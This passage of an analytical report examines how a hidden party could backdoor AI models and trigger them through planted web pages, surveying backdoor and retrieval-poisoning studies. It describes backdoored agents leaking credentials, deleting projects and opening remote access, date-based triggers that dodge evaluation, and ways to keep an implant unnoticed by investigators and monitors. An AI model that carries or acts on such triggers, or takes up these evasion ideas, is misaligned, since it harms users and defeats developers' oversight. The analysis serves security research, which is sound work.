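Agents could view many Wikipedia pages even if they account for a small share of its traffic. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reports that people viewed 12.4 billion Wikipedia pages in May 2026 and that machines make up 35% of the traffic, which implies roughly 6.7 billion machine views. If agents made a hypothetical 1% of those, they would have viewed 67 million pages that month.

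How many pages a session reads depends on the product and the task. In *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), answers from Microsoft's Copilot cited an average of 4.5 pages, and answers from ChatGPT cited 17.8. The number is smaller when a user supplies the address. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) recorded one to four requests per prompt across 15 tools.

Some sessions read nothing from the web. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 82% of answers from xAI's Grok cited no website. But *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that in March 2026 Grok cited sources for every question it was asked, with an average of 52 citations per question. The studies used different questions at different times, so an estimate of $N$ based on either could be badly wrong for another product or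 a later version.

By these standards, 200,000 sessions is a generous figure for a kettle review. If the page appeared in 10% of all kettle sessions, reaching that figure would take two million kettle sessions.

For a given page and service, the text usually either gets through or doesn't, so an extraction factor $x$ of 0.6 makes sense only as an average over many pages and services. None of the three services that Chen and colleagues tested in detail returned text that a page supplied only through scripts. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page, and OpenAI's rejected four of eight document formats.

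### Few sites, but many different pages

AI systems draw on a fairly small set of websites. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) counted 131,514 citations in answers to questions about 66 brands, asked in 12 languages. Of the 21,033 domains cited, 3,863 received 80% of the citations. Wikipedia was the most cited domain in 11 of the 12 languages, but it never received more than 5.7% of the citations in any language.

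The concentration of citations varies widely between products. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Liu et al., 2026) covers 17,211 citations from ten AI search platforms. The 20 most cited domains received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. On ByteDance's Doubao app, a single domain received 28.6%.

Traffic shows a similar pattern. Akamai, which also delivers web pages for other companies, reports that AI bot traffic to its customers rose by 185 million requests a day. The 20 customers with the most such traffic gained 203 million, so traffic to the rest must have fallen.

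Some popular sites let strangers publish. In Liu and colleagues' study, ordinary users could publish on an average of 8.2 of the ten domains that each platform cited most. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Other popular sources, such as government websites, are much harder to publish on. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), government websites received 33% of the citations to the 25 most cited domains.

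A page on a popular site isn't necessarily popular itself. *Scoring With the Engine* compared the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in June 2026. Of 528 pages, 509 were cited by only one of the four services, and none by all four. Only one of the 356 domains was cited by all four. Żatuchin points out that systems can also read pages they don't cite, so citations understate the overlap somewhat.

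This makes the $m$ in the formula vary widely from page to page. A model might run 30% of all sessions, but a page that only one service reads will have an $m$ close to 1 if that service uses the model and close to 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example, the page would produce 114,000 activations or none. A principal who wanted to reach several services reliably would need text on many pages, and each extra page would give someone another chance to notice the text.

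### Choosing an audience by choosing a page

The same unevenness lets a principal select an audience without contacting anyone in it. A page about kettles attracts agents that are shopping, and the documentation for a backup tool attracts agents that manage backups. Language narrows the audience too. In Żatuchin's data, Wikipedia was the most cited domain in every language except Lithuanian, where a local business newspaper's site led. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese and English platforms cited largely separate sets of sites.

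Suppose 2,000 sessions read the backup tool's documentation, and the model share, extraction and trigger rates are the same as before. That gives 342 activations. If 60% of these agents have consequential permissions, because managing backups requires them, about 205 activations occur in agents with such permissions. All these numbers are invented.

The popular page still produces eight times as many useful activations as the documentation page. But it also activates 32,490 agents that can't do anything useful for a saboteur, compared with 137 for the documentation page, and any of these agents might behave oddly in front of a user.

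A niche page is therefore better suited to sabotage, and a popular one to slanted advice. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that more than 95% of AI traffic went to retail, media and travel, which seems to fit slanted advice better. But *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) calls the coding agent the most mature kind of agent on the web. Coding agents regularly look up documentation and often have permission to change files.

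The principal can target a topic but can't exclude particular people, so the documentation page will also reach students, competitors and perhaps a security researcher testing agents in an isolated environment.

### Why the activations are correlated

A shared implant differs from ordinary errors in an important way that expected values don't show. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake on a given day. If the mistakes are independent, about 10 agents will make one, and even 30 would be very unusual.

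Now suppose the agents make no mistakes of their own but share an implant and all read the same page, which has a 1% chance of containing the trigger on any given day. If the trigger always works, the average is still 10 harmful actions a day. But on 99 days out of 100 nothing happens, and on the remaining day all 1,000 agents act. The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 100.

Matsuoka gives this as one reason a shared implant could do unusual damage, because failures would no longer be independent, as is usually assumed. A company might have one agent propose refunds and a second approve them. If both run the same implanted model and read the same customer complaint, the second check adds very little protection.

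Correlation also gives investigators a pattern to look for. Each shopper sees one questionable recommendation, which could be an ordinary mistake. But an AI company that compares sessions in which the agent read the page with similar sessions in which it didn't would see the same shift in recommendations thousands of times.

### The cost of reach

Widespread use of the implanted model increases the number of accidents as well as the number of intended activations. The planted page produces activations only when an instance reads that page. A false activation can happen whenever an affected instance reads anything at all. Suppose that affected instances read 10 billion pages in a year, and that one read in a million activates the implant by accident:

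$$10{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 10{,}000$$

These numbers are also invented, but 10 billion is a plausible scale, since machines view that many Wikipedia pages in about six weeks, though many of those machines are crawlers. About 27 accidents would happen a day, starting when the model was released, perhaps long before the principal planted anything. In each one, a user would see the hidden behavior at a time the principal didn't choose. Investigators who collected enough of these accidents might work out the trigger from what the pages have in common.

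With the popular page, 34,200 of the 44,200 activations would be intended, or 77%. With the backup documentation, only 342 of 10,342 would be, or about 3%. A smaller audience doesn't reduce the number of accidental activations, because they depend on everything the affected instances read. To keep accidental activations below a tenth of the intended ones, the principal in the backup example would need a false activation rate below about 3.4 in a billion.

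Accidental firings are correlated too. If the trigger is a phrase, they depend on which pages happen to contain it. Galilee and colleagues report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Rereading a page without the phrase adds no risk, but if a popular page contains the phrase by chance, the implant may fire every time an affected instance reads it. A principal might see no accidental firings for months and then tens of thousands in a week.

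The false activation rate is hard to know in advance. If an implant stays dormant through $n$ randomly chosen pages, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million pages, or about 7.5 billion tokens at the average page length that Anthropic gives. Showing that it is below 3.4 in a billion would take nearly 900 million pages. Published tests of trigger accuracy are often much smaller. Lamerton and Roger, for example, used 40 conversations, and a model that stayed dormant in all of them could still have a false activation rate of 7%.

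How much an accidental activation harms the principal depends on the action. A loyal model that praises kettle B after reading a genuine news story about the manufacturer gives the principal a recommendation at very little risk. But if an agent deletes a company's backups because of a chance phrase in a manual, the victim will investigate, and the principal may lose the implant before ever using it. An implant for sabotage therefore needs a much rarer trigger than one for favoritism, and somebody has to plant a rare trigger where the right agents will read it.

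## Experiments with triggers in the material an agent reads

The estimates above assume that a trigger fires 95% of the time once an affected model has read it. Since 2024, researchers have measured this rate by backdooring agents and putting the trigger in a web page, a search result or a tool's output. Many report rates above 90%. The rate can drop sharply when the agent is doing something unlike its training tasks, as will often be the case when a stranger's agent reads a planted page.

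### The first experiments

In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared a trigger in the user's request with one in the text that the environment returns to the agent. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on several kinds of agent task and taught it to favor Adidas sneakers in the WebShop store. In one version, any request for sneakers activated the backdoor. In the other, the agent searched as usual, and the backdoor activated if the results included Adidas sneakers. Each version used 50 poisoned examples, or 2.6% of the training data. The trigger in the request worked in every test, and the one in the search results worked in 78%.

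Clean models also behaved this way in 7% to 9% of the search-result tests, so the backdoor added about 70 percentage points. On shopping requests unrelated to sneakers, the backdoored agent scored 65 and the clean agent scored 59. But when Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, the backdoored agent's score fell to 40, compared with 64 for the clean agent, because it ignored products that suited the user better.

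This trigger appears in any store that stocks the brand, so nobody has to plant it. The favored company would gain a little from each of many searches but couldn't choose when the agents act.

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested triggers that an attacker hides in the environment for the agent to find. For a web navigation agent, the trigger was an invisible button in the page's code, which the agent clicked. For a shopping agent, it was a particular product, which the agent bought. The researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning data for three open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor activated in 91% to 100% of navigation tests and 94% to 100% of shopping tests. For an operating-system agent with the trigger in the user's command, the rate was slightly lower, at 85% to 100%.

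Yang and colleagues concluded that a trigger in the environment is harder for models to learn than one in the request. The *BadAgent* results show no such gap, perhaps because the trigger's location stops mattering with so much poisoned data.

None of the *BadAgent* models misfired on clean inputs, but they were given few tests. Most of the navigation scores are multiples of one-thirteenth, which suggests there were only 13 test tasks. An implant that stays dormant in 13 tasks could still have a false activation rate of 20%.

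### Much less poisoned data

By October 2025, far fewer poisoned examples were enough. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used two standard sets of agent tasks: τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to serve retail customers, and WebArena, where it completes tasks on websites. The trigger, placed in a tool's output or in a part of the page that human visitors don't see, made the agent send private information to an outside server.

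In the tool tasks, the backdoor activated 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the training data), but only 1% of the time with 80 examples and never with 40. In the web tasks, it activated 99% of the time with 454 poisoned examples (1% of the training data). The backdoored agents completed their legitimate tasks about as often as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who watched only task performance would not notice the backdoor.

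With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger that resembled ordinary page text worked in 98% of tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate to 59%, but the agent's success rate on normal tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A random string would suit sabotage because it almost never occurs by chance, but in this experiment it was the hardest trigger to install without damaging the model.

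### Coding agents in unfamiliar repositories

In November 2026, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a more demanding test, described in *Kerkoporta*. They backdoored two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, for use in coding agents. The trigger reached the agent through a tool result, such as the contents of a file it had opened. The agent then issued a command chosen in advance, which deleted the project, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote access.

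On new tasks of the kind used in training, the backdoor succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials. The researchers then placed the trigger in five popular open-source repositories that the models had not trained on. The success rate fell to between 33% and 63% with one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and was 84% to 95% with one for every two.

The results from unfamiliar repositories are a better guide to how a broadcast would work, because a hidden principal can't know what a stranger's agent will be doing when it reads the trigger. The very high rates for 1% to 2.5% poisoned data in *Malice in Agentland* came from test tasks that closely resembled the training tasks, so they may overstate how well a planted page would work.

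The harness also affected how often the models activated. Syros and colleagues prepared the training data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and the two models activated in 97% and 91% of trials under it. The rates fell to 74% and 77% under Pi, an open-source harness with similar tools, and to 37% and 63% under OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands through a different interface. If the trigger for the popular kettle page fired only 37% of the time, it would produce about 13,400 activations instead of 34,200.

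The activation rates behind these averages varied widely between repositories. Some repositories kept a high rate under every harness, while others fell to a very low rate under Codex. A planted text might therefore work on nearly every agent of one product and almost none of another, even when both use the same model.

False activations were uneven too. In 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, command and amount of poison, the backdoor never activated without its trigger. In the remaining combination, the false activation rate averaged 5%, entirely because of one repository where it was 25%. This is a small example of the clustering of accidents described earlier.

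Syros and colleagues also built a backdoor designed to activate only if the agent had read the trigger and its harness offered a particular tool, like the double trigger that Banerjee and Aarne proposed. With both present, the smaller model activated in 63% of trials and the larger in 95%. Without the tool, or under a different harness, neither activated. So a public text can target one product's agents among all its readers, although the larger model also activated in 1% to 5% of trials without the trigger.

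Adding the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%, and the larger one's fell from 54.3% to 47.4%. Further training on clean tasks brought the smaller model back to 40.9% but left the larger at 47.3%, partly because more of its runs hit the time limit. On a second benchmark, the smaller model's final score was 35.6%, up from 31.0% before the backdoor was added. The original model had not received the extra training, so the two scores aren't a fair comparison of backdoored and clean models.

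The models' written reasoning mentioned the trigger before they acted on it, so anyone monitoring that reasoning had a chance to catch them. In versions that lacked these mentions, activation in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less.

### Triggers that start with the user

Some agent backdoors that seem relevant to planted text depend on the user's message. In *Chain-of-Trigger*, the first part of the trigger is a phrase in the user's instruction, and the later parts are details on store pages the agent then visits. Four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters followed the full sequence in 95% to 100% of tests at each step. The parts on the pages worked alone at most 4% of the time. A planted page would therefore have almost no effect unless the user's request already contained the phrase.

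In the same experiment, training on a mix that included backdoored data raised one shopping agent's success score from 0.38 to 0.68. Clean data alone raised it to 0.56, so more than half of the gain came from the extra training. Qwen3-8B, which had no earlier training on this store, scored higher after clean training (0.18) than after training on the backdoored mix (0.10).

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, also put the trigger in the user's question. The trigger is one to five ordinary words from a field such as livestreaming or dementia care, and when the agent reads them, it leaks what it has stored about the user. Across three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the backdoor activated on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing the trigger. It also activated on 0.1% to 1.2% of 5,000 general questions without the trigger, and did so less often when the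 trigger had more words.

Even 0.1% would be far too high for sabotage through the web, since it is about 300,000 times the rate tolerable in the backup documentation example. Common words also have a disadvantage that this measurement doesn't capture, because it counts every genuine question containing them as a correct activation.

Zhang and Pei suggest that words in retrieved documents could reactivate the backdoor later in a conversation, even if the user's next message doesn't contain them. They estimate that an agent could leak nearly eight of ten personal details within five turns. They assume that reactivation works and that the user keeps cooperating, so the estimate isn't evidence that a retrieved document can serve as the trigger.

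The table compares the six studies. Several of them also tested other configurations.

| Study | Where the trigger was | Poisoned training data | Activation | False activations | Normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Search results | 2.6% | 78% | Clean models acted the same way in 7–9% of tests | Little change |
| *BadAgent*, web tasks | Page code or product listing | 50% | 91–100% | None seen | Mostly little change |
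| Boisvert and colleagues | Tool output or page code | 1–2.5% | 97–99% | Not one of the study's two metrics | Similar to clean training |
| *Chain-of-Trigger* | User's request, then store pages | Clean examples were the largest group | 95–100% per step | 0–4% with part of the trigger | Same as or better than the original models |
| Zhang and Pei | User's question | 2,500 examples per trigger | 94–99% | 0.1–1.2% | Conversation score down 0.9% |
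| Syros and colleagues | Tool output, unfamiliar repositories | Equal to 25% or 50% of the clean examples | 33–63% or 84–95% | None, except 5% in one condition | Coding score down 5–7 points before further training |

### What the tests on closed models measure

All six studies used open models, which anyone can retrain. Feng, Li and colleagues (*BackdoorAgent*, 2026) also included closed models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they didn't train a backdoor into any of them. They altered the agent's planning, memory or tools and counted how often it then did what the attacker wanted. The results show how easily such changes can steer a model with no backdoor. They may apply to an implant in stored memory, but they don't measure how reliably an implant in the weights responds to a trigger.

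Tampering with memory worked best, with average success of 78% on the GPT models and 55% on Claude. Tampering with tools and the environment averaged 60% on the GPT models and 23% on Claude. The paper's abstract presents the GPT figures as the share of triggers that persist, but they are average attack success rates. The memory result depended on heavy contamination, with success on the GPT models rising from 53% when a tenth of the memory was poisoned to 98% when half was.

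These averages leave out the web task, which is closest to a planted page. On that task, Feng and colleagues tested two attacks delivered through tools or the environment. Neither attack ever worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both succeeded at most 14% of the time on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-VL. On Gemini 3 Flash, one succeeded 5% of the time and the other 95%. Vulnerability differs so much between models that an average is of little use for judging any particular one.

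### Triggers nobody has to plant

A hidden principal may be able to use news of real events as a signal instead of planting one. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its training cutoff, so its training data can't describe later events. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that models can distinguish past events from future ones, and that probes reading a model's internal activity can distinguish them with 90% accuracy. They point out that recognizing future events could form part of a backdoor trigger. The backdoor would stay dormant during training and evaluation, which mostly use data about events that have already happened.

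News from after the cutoff would reach almost every agent that browses. The principal would need no page or publishing account and would leave no planted text for investigators to find.

Such a trigger gives poor control over timing, however. Developers usually release a model months after its cutoff, so a browsing agent would see unfamiliar news on its first day. The model could infer from this that it is probably in use, but not that a chosen moment has arrived. A specific event, such as the result of a particular election, would give a clearer signal, but the principal would have to choose it in advance, as with a date. Developers can also test a model on current news before release, which might activate the implant while they are watching.

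The 90% accuracy figure is also low for a trigger. Even if an implant misclassified only one event in a thousand, it would activate often during testing. Requiring many unfamiliar events before activation might reduce false activations, but it would make the timing even less precise.

A stated date is a more reliable trigger. *PoisonBench* (2024) describes models with a backdoor tied to the current year given in the prompt. Among years not seen in training, a later year worked almost as well as the original trigger and earlier years had almost no effect, so the models had learned a cutoff year and not just a fixed string. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports on SilentCall, an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues. Its agents behave normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then leak credentials while doing the user's task. They activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests,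 more reliably than most triggers in web pages or tool results.

The harness can supply other facts that serve as triggers. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each agent's system prompt records the user's location and network address, and some backdoors respond to a particular city or range of addresses. This would let a principal select victims by place or organization, which is hard to do with a public page. It would work only in products that give the model this information.

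A planted page has a clear advantage over these signals because the principal can wait until the model is in use to decide whether and when to send it.

### Installing an implant through public data

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker controls the training data, as someone who publishes a backdoored open-weight model does. Such a publisher can easily poison half of the examples, but an outsider has to get poisoned text into data that other people collect. Carlini and colleagues had studied how adversarial content can enter datasets gathered from the web, but it was unclear how much of it an attack would need as those datasets grew.

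Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model hardly depends on the size of the training dataset. About 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Developers therefore gain little protection from diluting poisoned documents with more clean data.

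The main experiment implanted a very simple behavior, which was to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hidden principal would want the model to carry out a useful action or advance someone's interests, and to keep doing so after the developer has trained it as an assistant. The 250-document result doesn't show that so few documents could implant anything that complicated.

Boisvert and colleagues tested a way for the same web text to install a backdoor and later trigger it. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a larger one at work. Without directly accessing the dataset or the model, the researchers put an instruction in some of the pages and tool outputs that the larger agent encountered. When the larger agent obeyed, the recording became a training example, and the smaller agent learned to obey the same text.

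After this training, the instruction worked on the smaller agents in 100% of tool tasks, up from 17%, and in 92% of web tasks, up from 41%. For the web agent, the poisoned recordings also had to pass two stages of automated labeling and quality checks.

The attack still required many poisoned examples, which made up 5% of the tool data and 2.3% of the web data, or 1,242 recorded steps. Someone with a few pages on the open web would normally supply a much smaller share. The planted text was also a readable command, so the attack combined a backdoor with prompt injection. To work both during training and afterward, the text would have to stay online until the trained agent was in use, or the attacker would have to publish it again.

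An ordinary training crawler can also add a web page to a future model's training data. The page would have to teach the hidden behavior along with the trigger phrase, since the model can't learn the behavior from the phrase alone.

### Whether the implant survives further training

An implant is useful for a later broadcast only if it is still there when the signal arrives. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave differently depending on the year stated in the prompt, and found that this behavior could survive standard safety training. Wang, Xue and colleagues later found similar persistence in agents. After they trained their *BadAgent* models further on clean data, the backdoors still activated at least 90% of the time.

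Boisvert and colleagues further trained heavily poisoned models on thousands of clean examples. Activation stayed above 90% in the tool tasks and at 100% in the web tasks. The tool model had learned the backdoor in retail tasks and the researchers tested it on airline tasks, so its high activation fits the finding in *Kerkoporta* that heavily poisoned models carry a backdoor over to unfamiliar work.

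Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, didn't remove the backdoor either. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, it raised success on normal tasks from 35% to about 45%, while activation stayed at almost 100%. The further training in *Kerkoporta* was also reinforcement learning, and it changed activation by less than two percentage points. This is probably because the trigger never appears during such training and the reward depends only on completing the task, so nothing discourages the hidden behavior.

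### From one trained action to a broadcast

The models in most of these experiments are far smaller than those behind popular assistants. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. With 5% of the data poisoned, Boisvert and colleagues measured an activation rate of 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. But the largest current models are much bigger than these and go through much more training before release.

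The backdoored agents also carried out a fixed action, and some of these actions fit the task better than others. Boisvert and colleagues trained one web agent to leave its task and open a different website, which it did in 69% of triggered tests. It completed 5% of its tasks, so users would soon have noticed a problem. None of these experiments tests the third kettle case, in which a loyal model reads an ordinary-looking remark on a web page and chooses its own response.

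Each trial also involved a single agent, and the researchers placed the trigger where that agent would read it. A 90% success rate in these trials doesn't mean 90% of the agents reading one real page would respond, since agents that share a text and a harness would tend to succeed or fail together. The trials don't measure whether a search engine or document store would have returned the text to the agents.

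## Experiments on whether planted text is retrieved and kept

An agent can respond to planted text only if it reads the page, but many tests skip retrieval and put the text straight into the model's context. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) describes the same gap in research on how website owners get their pages into AI answers, which mostly assumes that a rewritten page will still be retrieved. In the formula for activations, retrieval largely determines $N$, the number of sessions that fetch the page.

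### How a search picks a few passages from many

A RAG system can't fit a million documents into a model's context, so it usually splits them into passages, ranks the passages against a query and keeps the top few, often five or ten.

One way to rank passages uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If $q$ is the list for the query and $d$ the list for a passage, the software compares them by cosine similarity:

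$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and usually much lower when the texts are unrelated. A system that keeps five passages will include a planted one only if fewer than five others score higher. Suppose a user asks about quiet kettles and the fifth-best review scores 0.80. A page about garden furniture might score 0.15, so the agent won't see it, even if it contains a trigger that would work.

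Keyword ranking counts how many of the query's words a passage contains and gives rare words more weight. The most common version is called BM25. Hybrid search combines the two. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, scales both scores to between 0 and 1 and mixes them with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \, v + (1 - \alpha) \, b$$

Here $v$ is the embedding score and $b$ is the keyword score. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a planted passage that matches the query's embedding perfectly but shares few of its words ($v = 1$, $b = 0.1$) scores 0.55, while a genuine review with $v = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 0.85. Some systems then rerank the results, using a slower model that reads the best candidates alongside the query and reorders them.

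Agents often search several times. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. Since the agent writes its own queries, someone planting text has to anticipate the agent's wording as well as the user's.

Web assistants can add further steps. *HackedGPT* (2025), a study of ChatGPT by the security company Tenable, found that a search returned sites with short snippets. ChatGPT answered from the snippets if it could and opened pages only if it needed more, so a trigger deep in a highly ranked page might go unread. Tenable also concluded that a separate, more limited model read the opened pages and passed its output to ChatGPT. If only the main model carried an implant, the trigger would have to appear in that output, and a summary could easily drop a fixed phrase.

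A planter can avoid competing for rank by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Tenable put an instruction in the comments of its own test blogs, and the model that read the page followed it when a user asked for a summary. This works if the agent fetches the whole page. If a store splits pages into passages, the comment may end up in a separate passage and have to rank on its own.

### Tests on fixed collections

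*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reported an early attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, with average success above 80% when less than 0.1% of the stored entries were poisoned. But the user's query had to contain specially chosen words, and choosing them required access to the internals of the retrieval model. Ordinary users wouldn't type those words, so the result is weak evidence about whether planted text can signal many agents at once.

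Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used ordinary queries instead. They took 100 queries from each of 11 standard search collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and planted one item per query. A plain planted instruction never reached the top five results in any collection. When they added a short prefix tuned to the query, the item reached the top five almost every time in seven collections and typically more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. They call this prefix a trigger, but it acts on the search software and is unrelated to an implant.

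Whether the planted item was retrieved depended on how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched the query. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, that document's similarity averaged 0.75 when the planted item was retrieved and reached as high as 0.82 when it wasn't. Planting text is therefore easier for a question that few documents answer well than for one about kettles, which have many reviews.

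Simply repeating the query in the planted text succeeded about 20% of the time in one of Chang and colleagues' collections, whereas *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) reports 100% success on two datasets with a different embedding model.

According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), a single poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it. This makes it possible to broadcast through a document store, but Chang and colleagues tuned each item to a single query. Rewording the query reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most datasets, so one text can reach many people who ask the same question in different words. Reaching people who ask different questions would normally take more texts.

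The planter also needs to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. A prefix tuned to one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached the top five results only 10% of the time with OpenAI's model. Thornton found a similar limit in a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. Planted documents tuned to other collections never succeeded, while those tuned to the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second every time.

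### Retrieval designs that lowered exposure

Thornton's main test compared embedding search with hybrid search on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each of the 50 attacks planted two documents, and both had to reach the top five results for the attack to succeed. This happened in 38% of attacks under embedding search and in none under hybrid search. Attacks tuned to both kinds of ranking succeeded 20% to 44% of the time, but Thornton ran these on a sample of only 2,000 documents, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

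On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search made no difference, and both planted documents reached the results in all 25 trials. Thornton still counts this as 0% success because the documents also appeared for at least 92% of harmless queries, which would make a targeted attack conspicuous. Appearing for so many queries might help someone broadcasting a trigger, since it would reach more readers. Thornton attributes the result to the planted security terms, which stood out in a general encyclopedia, so any query with a related word brought up the documents.

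Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested a filter that withholds suspicious pages before they reach the context. They ran 300 queries on 5,183 scientific abstracts plus four kinds of planted page, all written to match the query. Without the filter, the planted page reached the top ten 94% of the time under keyword search and 92% under a hybrid search that mixed two rankings. The hybrid gave little protection because the planted pages did well on both rankings. The filter reduced these rates to 16% and 15% while withholding about 0.6% of clean results.

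The filter combines relevance with signs of search spam and resemblance to an instruction. A trigger hidden in ordinary prose wouldn't resemble an instruction, so the filter would have to rely on the other two signals. Zhou and colleagues also tried screening for search spam alone, which reduced exposure to 14% but made the ranking of clean results much worse. They fixed the planted pages in advance, so they didn't test pages adapted to the filter.

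### Reaching the context is only half of it

Retrieving planted text often isn't enough to make a clean model follow it. Chang and colleagues gave agents a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron and asked ten common questions, with one planted email per question. The best version of the planted email almost always reached the top five results, but its effect depended on the instruction it contained. A single GPT-4o agent sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 98% of runs, but ran a malicious script in only 2%. A team of GPT-4o agents ran the script in 80% of runs, perhaps because the agent running it never saw the email and trusted its teammates. Zhou and colleagues tested two small models on 104 cases and couldn't confirm any hijackings, even without the filter.

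Agents that search repeatedly can also recover from a bad result. In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on three sets of questions that require several searches. They planted five documents for each query they saw the agent make. With the two reasoning models, the older attacks they report produced the attacker's answer at most 10% of the time, though one of these attacks reached 46% with another model. In the example they describe, the agent noticed that the planted document conflicted with its task and went back to the original question.

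Choi and colleagues then used a series of documents that led the agent from one search to the next. The agent gave the attacker's answer 23% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and question set. In one of the worst cases, accuracy fell from 75% to 20%. When the attacker couldn't observe the agent's intermediate searches, the attack succeeded against the reasoning models 23% to 38% of the time.

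*SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic RAG, seems to point the other way, warning that every further search is another chance to encounter planted text. Both can be true. More searching increases exposure, but it also gives a clean model more opportunities to notice that something is wrong. If each search had an independent 2% chance of returning a planted page, an agent that searched ten times would encounter it in about 18% of sessions:

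$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

A backdoored model may act as soon as it reads the trigger, in which case later searches don't help it recover. Repeated searching could therefore make clean agents safer but backdoored agents easier to reach. None of these studies tested this, because none used a model with a backdoor in its weights.

### Live search engines

The results from fixed collections apply best to private document stores, which work similarly. On the open web, a search engine has to discover a page before it can rank it. It may then use links, freshness and the site's reputation to rank the page, and it may remove the page as spam. Choi and colleagues assume that the search engine has indexed the planted documents, and they list indexing delay, domain authority, source filtering and moderation as factors that could change their results. Zhou and colleagues' collection has no links,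 dates or publisher reputations.

Chang and colleagues didn't test live deployments, hybrid search or reranking. Their finding that untuned text never gets retrieved probably holds on the web too, at least for subjects with many good pages. The near-perfect rates for tuned text are much less likely to hold, since they depend on tuning the text to one known embedding model. Thornton's hybrid result is weak evidence of this, because a web search engine combines many more than two signals.

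The live tests are few and small. Tenable built websites on niche subjects, including one about its own research team under an invented name. When asked about the team, ChatGPT used the site as a source, and it followed a planted instruction once OpenAI's crawler had picked up the changed page. Tenable expected Bing, which supplied part of the index, to be much less likely to list a page that contained only an injection. The site showed the instruction only to OpenAI's software. Any site can serve agents different content from what it shows people, so a person who inspects a page can't be sure what agents read there. OpenAI worked with Tenable to fix some of the vulnerabilities, so the same test might not work today.

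In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted a joke page about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. Futurism reports that less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims, while Anthropic's Claude was not. The page contained false claims but no instructions, and in that respect it is closer to a trigger written in ordinary prose than most laboratory attacks are.

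However, Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for this topic, so it is easy to dominate. Tenable's niche sites had the same advantage. A new page is retrieved most easily for questions that few other pages answer, and often few people ask those questions. A principal who wants a large audience has to outrank established pages or get text onto them. Neither live test tried to outrank established pages on a popular subject, so the retrieval rate for a new kettle page is still unknown.

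### Text that stays after the page is gone

Many agents now save notes for later sessions, so text from a web page can outlast the session that fetched it. Tenable used a planted instruction to make ChatGPT save a memory, which affected the user's later conversations.

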